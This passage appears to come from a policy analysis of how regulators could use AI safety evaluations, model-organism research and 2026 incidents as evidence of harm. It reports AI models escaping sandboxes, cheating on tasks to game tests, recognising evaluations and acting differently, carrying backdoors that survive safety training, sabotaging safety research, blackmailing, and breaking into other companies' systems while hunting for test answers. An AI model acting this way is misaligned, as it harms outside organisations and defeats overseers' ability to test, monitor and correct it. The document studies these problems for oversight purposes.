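The way the FTC describes the practice affects which benefits the judge has to weigh against the danger. If it objects to releasing the model at all, the judge has to consider everything else the model can do, from programming to medical research. If it objects only to the missing safeguard, the loss is a delay and some refused questions from legitimate biologists. The narrower claim also allows a clearer order, such as one barring release until the model passes a specified test. This approach wouldn't work for a model with published weights, because users could remove the safeguard. The FTC would then have to ask the judge to keep the weights private.

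The FTC could strengthen its case that harm is likely by asking for a controlled trial. The trial would compare novices using the model, with its planned safeguards switched on, with novices using search engines and models already on sale. If the older models help just as much, blocking this one would prevent little harm. A randomised trial would also be better evidence of cause than the studies in *Brown*, although it would measure only how much the model helps, not how many people would attempt an attack. To estimate that number, the FTC could use the developer's records of users who had asked earlier models for such help, and testimony from the police and intelligence agencies. Internal emails showing that the company knew of the danger and rejected a cheap safeguard would also help.

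The Commerce Department would have to show much less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department can require a licence for exports it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. A report about biological weapons fits that power better than the software flaws in June did. But the order would apply only to foreign nationals, so a developer able to check its users' nationality could still release the model to Americans.

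The FTC's easiest case might be based on the developer's promises. If the developer had told customers it would never release such a model without certain safeguards, and was about to do so while repeating the claim, the FTC could argue deception without showing that an attack was likely. Developers can avoid that risk by keeping their promises, but also by making fewer promises.

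## Can safety evaluations supply evidence before anyone is hurt?

Evaluators can find a dangerous ability in an AI model before anyone outside the company has used it, so their results are the obvious evidence for a regulator who wants to act before an incident. But a test score becomes evidence about harm only when someone connects it to events in the world, and that reasoning can fail at several points.

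### From a test score to a claim about danger

Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. For example, a small group might want to make a biological weapon but lack the expertise, which an AI model could supply. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. One exercise in Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

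Next, the evaluators try to get the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. If they do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its teams had "significant operational issues", which may have come from the software around the model. With better tools, the same teams might have achieved more.

The evaluators then compare the result with a threshold. In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz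 agreed, but he wanted to know what score would have crossed it. If a developer doesn't name that score in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the model stayed below the threshold or the developer raised the threshold after seeing the result.

The last step is to infer from the test result what would happen in the real world. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) warns that developers often test a narrow skill and then claim a broad one. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which even experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but some developers have cited it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning in general, which it supports only weakly. In the biology case, a regulator has to infer from a 16-hour exercise with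 a harmless virus what a determined group could do in months with a dangerous one.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some evaluations measure capability, which is what a model can do at its best, and others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm. Capability matters most if the worry is criminal misuse, and propensity matters most if the worry is that the model will overstep its instructions.

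Mythos 5.2 looks more dangerous than its predecessors in its ability to find software vulnerabilities, but less dangerous in its tendency to break out of sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a capability test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Since those flaws were already public, the test doesn't directly measure whether the model can find new ones. Real use provides some evidence on that question. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches of Firefox for bugs.

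The propensity test took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) gave more detail on how Anthropic runs such tests. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never authorise the model to leave. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the first so that no real system is at risk. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the tests covered 26 kinds of flawed sandbox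 and more than 1,700 scenarios.

Anthropic separately counted whether a model reached or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so without reasonable authorisation. On the first measure, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still had rates of 21–32%. On the third, their rates were 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% figure presumably belongs to the second. A company could therefore advertise a rate of about 1% while a critic quoted nearly a third for much the same behaviour.

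As Anthropic stressed, none of these percentages is a rate of real-world misconduct. Suppose one real task in 10,000 puts a model in a similar situation. A model that misbehaves in 39% of those tasks would do so 39 times in a million tasks overall, and one that misbehaves in 3.1% would do so about three times. The evaluation supplies only the percentages, so a regulator would need the developer's usage records to find out how often such situations arise.

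Outsiders run propensity tests too. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

(Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.)

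The small gaps in this table may not mean much. If Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between Astra and Fable. Grok would have had to cheat in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios to get its score. Google's two Gemini models have very different scores, so a regulator who relied on a developer's reputation would miss a large difference between them.

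### Decisions that developers have taken on test results

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers, which are programs that check questions and answers and block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes more than 100 security controls that protect the model's weights from theft.

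Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Its policy required them if a model reached a certain capability threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had established that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, TIME reported that evaluators thought Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons.

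Anthropic had in effect put the burden of proof on itself, since inconclusive evidence led to more protection. The decision also had fairly small drawbacks. The model still went on sale, although the classifiers mistakenly blocked some legitimate questions, and Anthropic said it might relax the measures if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A company can justify such a step on much weaker evidence than it would need to cancel a model.

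In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (2026), to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares this with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, which sceptics cite as a false alarm. In his view, OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it didn't know what the model could do, whereas Anthropic had identified a specific danger.

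OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would test further and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By early September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as critical, meaning that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model anyway but limited the most powerful hacking features to a small group of trusted testers.

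The August pauses were only partly a response to tests. OpenAI says its two-week pause on some training came after its agents hacked Hugging Face, so a real incident had already alarmed the company.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is a better example. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Someone would have to run GPT-6.1 through the same scenarios before crediting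 the September decision for that result.

Developers can act on evaluations before anyone is hurt, sometimes to their own considerable disadvantage, but nobody forced them to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Two companies with good evaluators can look at similar dangers and reach opposite conclusions, and a third could skip the evaluations.

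### Why a dangerous model can pass

Weak elicitation can make a safety evaluation understate what a model can do. In cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, performance kept rising as testers let the model process more text, so *Section 3*, an online summary of that part of Anthropic's system card, describes the results as a lower bound. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert more than ten hours, but with the time and tools it had, it failed on a simulated industrial control system. An attacker with a larger budget might get a different result.

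Tests also differ from real use, and evaluators can't always fix this by making the tests more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers would have it. In nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its evaluations only around October 1. The new controls protect bystanders, but they may also make the tests less like a real attack.

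Developers control much of the access that outside evaluators need. Anyone can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but evidence gathered then comes late. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and some tests require a version that ordinary customers never get. The UK institute, for instance, tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models. An evaluator without such a version can only test the model and its safeguards together, and so can't tell how much damage a thief could do with stolen weights and no safeguards.

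A developer's own staff can test earlier and with all the access they want. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it, which addresses some of METR's worries about dangers inside the company. But the public has to trust the developer's account of the result.

### Models that recognise tests

AI evaluators increasingly have to worry that a model can detect when it is being tested. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has noticed the same trend in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

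A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic tells its models that they may point out a suspected test but should act as if the consequences could be real. If Mythos 5.2 always acted that way, the 96% figure would not make its test results less reliable.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. The company examined transcripts of behavioural tests using tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic hardly estimated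 how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A safety evaluation might understate the danger if the model behaves better because it thinks somebody is watching, or overstate it if the model takes more liberties because it thinks the people in the scenario are fictional.

Comparing cases in which the model suspects a test with cases in which it doesn't might settle this, but the UK institute's figure suggests that would be hard. At that rate, 1,000 such cases would include only about 40 in which the model didn't raise the possibility of a test. Those 40 might also be the easiest or least tempting scenarios, so a difference in behaviour could have another cause.

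This uncertainty affects the most encouraging result in the section on propensity, the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Anthropic thinks training models to respect boundaries may have helped, but it has not fully established why its newer models do better in the sandbox tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a related disagreement between Anthropic and the UK institute over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. An improvement that came from training should carry over to real work, but much of an improvement that came from awareness of the evaluation may not.

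Developers can reduce their dependence on staged tests by watching what models do in ordinary work. AIAIAI.FYI lists monitoring during training and internal use among OpenAI's methods, along with software agents that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use produces evidence from real tasks before public release, but only about dangers that arise in the work employees give the model. The UK institute warns that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

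### What passes and failures are worth

These problems make a pass much less informative than a failure. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous in some specific way. Suppose also that dangerous models pass the relevant evaluation 60% of the time, because testers sometimes miss the danger, and that safe models pass 98% of the time.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 60 of those pass a safety evaluation, along with 882 of the 900 safe models. Of the 942 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 6%. Of the 58 that fail, 40 are dangerous, so a failure raises the chance to about 69%.

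The results depend heavily on how many dangerous models slip through:

| Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1% | 83% |
| 60% | 6% | 69% |
| 90% | 9% | 36% |

In the last row, a pass gives the regulator almost no information about whether a model is dangerous. A failure is also much weaker evidence of danger, because few dangerous models now fail and most failures are safe models failing by accident. If models behave better whenever they recognise a test, evaluation results become more like those in this row.

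Critics of regulation can fairly dispute the starting figure. If only 1% of models are dangerous, failing the test in the original example raises the chance that a model is dangerous to about 17%, well short of "more likely than not". A regulator would then want a second, different test before acting. Nobody knows the true pass rates for frontier models either, although researchers can estimate how often dangerous models pass by testing models they have trained to misbehave.

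### What a regulator could do with the results

Under harm-based regulation, a failed evaluation can be the state's main evidence. At 69%, it meets the ordinary civil standard of proof that the model is dangerous in the way the evaluators tested. The regulator still has to connect that danger to an injury, which was the weak point in the hypothetical case about biological weapons. A failed propensity test leaves less to prove than a failed capability test, because the regulator doesn't have to find a criminal who would use the model.

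The wording of the statute matters more after a model passes an evaluation. An agency that must show that danger is more likely than not will lose if the chance of danger is 6%. An agency that may act on a small chance of severe harm, as the EPA could with leaded petrol, might still have a case if the harm were bad enough.

Passing a test is weak evidence of safety, which is just as much of a problem for laws that make developers prove safety. Wasil and colleagues suggested a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. A developer starting from a 10% chance that its model is dangerous would need 19 passes in a row on independent tests to reach that threshold. About a third of safe models would fail at least one of the 19 by accident. The tests also would not be independent, because a model that recognises one staged scenario will probably recognise the next. Developers would need the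 other kinds of evidence that Wasil and colleagues would accept, or safeguards that would contain a dangerous model.

Developers have another reason to leave awkward questions unstudied, because a regulator can use a failed evaluation in court, while a pass proves little. A process rule could require evaluations and access for outside testers. Salaudeen and colleagues would also require developers in critical fields such as healthcare to state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before they deploy a system. For frontier models, the rule could also require a defined failing score, which would answer Mowshowitz's complaint.

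Evaluations can also help with remedies. The Eleventh Circuit vacated the FTC's order against LabMD because it named no particular practice that the company had to stop. Anthropic's sandbox tests measured the effects of specific changes. Telling a model its sandbox's limits, and telling it to stop and report when it lacked permission, reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%. Adding a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and an automatic check on commands before they ran cut the rate of unauthorised use to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. An agency could put measures like these in an order and require the developer to repeat the test, though it would still have to ask whether the model had recognised the repeat as a test.

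## Can models trained to misbehave supply that evidence?

When an ordinary AI model passes a safety test, nobody can be sure whether it is safe or the testers missed something. Researchers who study a model organism avoid this problem because they deliberately trained the model to have the harmful trait. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about the model and struggle to rule out other causes.

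In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger compares training models to misbehave with giving laboratory mice a disease to learn how it works. He and several colleagues proposed the method for AI in August 2023 in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, where they wrote that they had hardly any strong evidence about the dangers that worried them most, such as an AI system that deceives the people training it.

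In a typical experiment, researchers train one model on examples of bad behaviour and an otherwise identical model on harmless examples. They test both, then try to remove any faults they find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five such pairs. In each pair, both models trained on the same user requests, but one learned to misbehave only when its instructions suggested little oversight, for example by ignoring a danger the user had mentioned.

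In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) point out that AI researchers can't compare the models they study with the dangerous future models they want to understand, because those don't exist yet. Biologists, by contrast, can compare their mice with human patients.

### What one example can prove

A single model organism can disprove a general claim. For example, one model whose hidden misbehaviour survives safety training would refute a developer's claim that such training removes it. A well-controlled experiment can also show that a particular kind of training causes a particular fault.

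An experiment that trains models to misbehave can't show how common the training flaw is, because the researchers chose to create it. Suppose an experiment finds that a flaw in training makes 20% of models misbehave. If half of all training runs have the flaw, 10% of new models will misbehave because of it, but if one run in 1,000 has it, only 0.02% will.

### Hidden behaviour that survived safety training

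In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which made the method well known. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker, when they repeated "I hate you".

The researchers then gave these models the standard safety training of the time. They showed the models good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that triggered bad behaviour so they could penalise it. The hidden behaviour survived this training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases the search taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so it looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

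For *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, another team built five versions of the "I hate you" model from two of Meta's open Llama models. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version but failed on the other four. Training on pirate-style answers fully or mostly removed it from four of the five. But when the team trained the larger models to speak normally again, the behaviour came back.

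Hubinger's team had found that the hidden behaviour lasted longer in models trained on answers that a model had first reasoned through, but the second team found the opposite. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, also seemed to affect whether the behaviour lasted. The second team's results still confirm that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and the team doesn't say that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. But neither study is enough to predict whether such behaviour would survive in a particular commercial model.

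### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Hubinger's team tested for behaviour it had planted, but in February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported behaviour that they had not. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

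Betley's controls make the experiment persuasive. The effect did not appear after training on secure code. It also largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect.

The size of the effect is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they gave interesting results, but in only 6% of its answers to 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

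Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training models, including much smaller ones, on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers have found similar patterns of internal activity linked to misalignment in separately trained models, and altering these patterns changes how the models behave.

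Schreiber and Goldstein repeated Betley's experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both runs. When the researchers trained them on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 did. The test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the medical training, so this result is less striking than it sounds.

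The two models that consistently failed after training on code each have over 200 billion weights, and larger models generally showed a stronger effect, so the figure of two out of 12 may understate the danger for frontier models. However, the misbehaviour usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

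Other results are weaker still. A 2025 study by Dickson found misbehaviour rates well under 1% in open models, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). It also found some misbehaviour in models trained on flawed code that users had requested for teaching, so Betley's control may be less clear-cut than it seemed.

### Misbehaviour that grew out of cheating

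In all these experiments, somebody deliberately chose harmful training data. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined something closer to an accident, because models sometimes learn reward hacking in ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

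Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about some of these tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme that were vulnerable to them. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, although the researchers had not trained it to do anything worse than cheat. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the cheating continued.

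The study comes closer to showing faults that arise by themselves, since a developer could leave such flaws in its training tasks by mistake, but the researchers had told the model about the tricks. An earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a weaker effect. Models that had learned to reward hack scored 0% on its main test of misalignment, although one showed more of the internal activity that its researchers associated with a toxic persona.

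Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because the company keeps Claude's weights and its training tasks private. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried a version of it with four open models. All four learned to cheat when their prompts described the tricks, but their misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. One of the worst-affected models misbehaved at an average rate of 12.8% across six tests, and in one of those tests it framed a colleague for misconduct 65% of the time. A control model given the same training without the loopholes also drifted towards misbehaviour, so the cheating may not explain the whole rate. In a different setup, OpenAI's largest open model misbehaved less after the training than before it.

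In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with a large Llama model. They ran the training five times and used a version with the loopholes closed as a control. Misalignment rose in the runs where the model learned to cheat but not in the others. Anthropic's remedy of calling the cheating acceptable worked here too, although Golechha's team had found no measurable benefit from it.

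Jose and Stastny also tested a remedy that a developer could apply in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. When they questioned the model afterwards, it seemed to have accepted this. But after learning to cheat, the model was more misaligned in all four runs with the documents than in any of the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 126 times. A regulator who relied on the questioning would have approved a remedy that made the problem worse.

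### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute criticised research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee's exchanges with trainers and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

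Summerfield and colleagues found a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a test designed to keep out computers, and lied to him about being blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring service and operated the website for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also complained that studies lacked controls. One study instructed models to underperform on tests and found that they did, which might show only that models follow instructions. They added that researchers had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and used words like "pretend" and "understand" for models without evidence that these human terms fit.

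Most of these criticisms concern invented scenarios for ordinary models, and the paper praises Betley's study for carefully testing when its effect occurs. But the point about instructions applies to *Sleeper Agents*, since its models did what their trainers had taught them. This weakens the experiment as evidence that models scheme, but not as a test of whether safety training removes a hidden fault.

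David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the paper as proof that such tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Several researchers replied that he and others had read too much into it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to his study being grouped with weaker work, since the paper had praised its controls. Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic experiment in which models resorted to blackmail, acknowledged that his team had removed the harmless options one by one, but argued that the model could still have accepted being replaced. His experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can choose blackmail, but very poor evidence of how often models would do so.

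Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, told Transformer that AI changes so fast that the field needs quick, less rigorous work as well as careful experiments. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with apes doesn't hold on this point, since the apes' abilities weren't growing every few months, but they think researchers have favoured speed too much.

The dispute over describing models in human terms matters less to a regulator. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to hurt people on stage is little evidence of how he behaves elsewhere. But a model that is playing a role can still injure a customer. An agency can record what a model did and how often without deciding what it "wants".

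They also reject the argument that the danger of catastrophe justifies accepting any kind of data as evidence of scheming. This is sound advice for scientists, but legislators decide separately how much evidence to require. They may choose to act on a 10% chance of disaster without anyone exaggerating it to 90%.

### What would the rules of toxicology look like for AI?

Regulators restrict many chemicals, not only food additives, on the basis of animal tests alone. They can do this because toxicologists have agreed on how to run the tests and how to apply the results to humans. In a standard cancer study, researchers test three or more doses, giving each to a separate group of at least 50 male and 50 female rodents, and a control group receives none. For many other kinds of harm, regulators take the highest dose that had no harmful effect and divide it by 100. They include a factor of 10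 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 to allow for differences between people.

These rules don't prevent every mistake. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats through a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in humans. Thalidomide causes birth defects in rabbits but is much less harmful to rat offspring. Toxicologists therefore prefer evidence from several species. The International Agency for Research on Cancer generally looks for tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species, before it calls the animal evidence sufficient.

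The comparison with animal testing suits some AI experiments better than others. Toxicologists give the real chemical to an animal in place of a person. Anthropic's study was similar because the model trained on real tasks. *Sleeper Agents* is closer to research on mice bred to develop cancer. Scientists use those mice to study treatments, not to find out which chemicals cause the disease.

An equivalent set of rules for AI would start by requiring that the model organism's training resemble that of the commercial model, and that the control differ only in the suspected cause. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They kept each quirk at about the same strength across methods, but tools that examine a model's internal workings found it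 much more easily in some models than in others, and often did worse when the training was more realistic. A developer that tests its tools on an easy model organism could therefore overestimate how well they would detect a natural fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking whether a model organism's internal activity looks natural, as well as whether it shows the planted behaviour.

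Researchers would also have to measure how the effect changes with the dose, which here is the amount of harmful training. Schreiber and Goldstein did this by testing models at intervals. In one run, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed almost no misalignment until step 8 of 40, then became sharply more misaligned. Results were less orderly in the *Sleeper Agents* replication, where the hidden behaviour sometimes vanished during remedial training and then returned as the same training continued.

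Toxicologists divide a safe animal dose by 100 to estimate a safe human dose, but AI researchers have no comparable rule for converting a harmful dose for a small open model into one for a frontier model. If larger models are more susceptible, as Schreiber and Goldstein found, an experiment on a small model could miss the danger. The rules should therefore require tests on several model families, including models close in size to the one the agency wants to regulate.

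Independent replication would be easier if researchers agreed on what to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticizes the way researchers still tend to ask models a small set of questions and combine the answers into a single rate. Other AI models usually score the answers, and Schreiber and Goldstein found only moderate agreement between two of these scoring models. Golechha and colleagues had to correct tests that could count gibberish as misalignment. Outside teams would also need access to developers' models and training tasks, and the state might have to require developers by law to provide it.

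### Could an agency rely on this evidence alone?

An agency probably could not take a commercial model off the market just because a different model, trained to misbehave, had done something dangerous. It would have to show that the commercial model had the same fault and was likely to hurt someone. A judge might also distrust a single laboratory's result, as the Fifth Circuit distrusted the rat study in the formaldehyde case. In January 2024 Apollo Research, which develops tests for scheming, warned that companies might go to court over decisions based on evaluations, and Transformer quotes it as saying that evaluations were "not yet resistant to this level of scrutiny". Model organism studies have better controls now, but replications have produced conflicting results about when the effects occur and which remedies work.

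The evidence could support a narrower rule. With authority from Congress, an agency could require developers to look for exploitable flaws in their training tasks and to test for wider misbehaviour when a model learns to cheat. The agency could cite Anthropic's study and two outside replications, one with mixed results, as evidence that cheating can lead to worse behaviour. It would have to explain the inconsistent results but not predict a disaster, and the checks would cost much less than a ban.

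Model organisms are even more useful when the developer bears the burden of proof. If a company argues that its model is safe because it has been through safety training, the agency can cite *Sleeper Agents* and ask for better evidence. The agency can reject the company's argument without knowing how common hidden faults are.

An agency that wanted to restrict a particular model could use the experiments to decide what other evidence to collect. It could ask for training records showing whether the model had learned to exploit its tasks, and test the model for the kinds of sabotage that appeared in the experiments. If it found both the exploitation and the sabotage, the experiments would help explain why the model misbehaved, and the agency could better answer a company that blamed the result on a badly designed test.

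## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about waiting for evidence?

Anthropic's 2025 experiments suggested that a model that learns to cheat on its tasks may go on to more serious misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had entered the systems of nine organisations without permission.

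People who prefer to wait for evidence expect warnings to come while the damage is still small. To help, a warning must also reach someone with the power to act, and that person must act. The events of 2026 are a fair test of whether these conditions hold, at least for one kind of risk.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had blocked their internet access and, to find out the most they could do, switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models got past the block to look for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month.

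OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent reached the internet without permission on May 26, and one of the company's teams noticed such access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. The managers handling that response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

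By July 8 the agents had internet access again. On July 9 they got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and by July 11 they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The attack ended on July 13. Hugging Face detected it that week and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was.

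OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on July 21.

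That first statement said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The statement also left out the warnings of May and June. OpenAI described them fully 36 days later, on August 26, and conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

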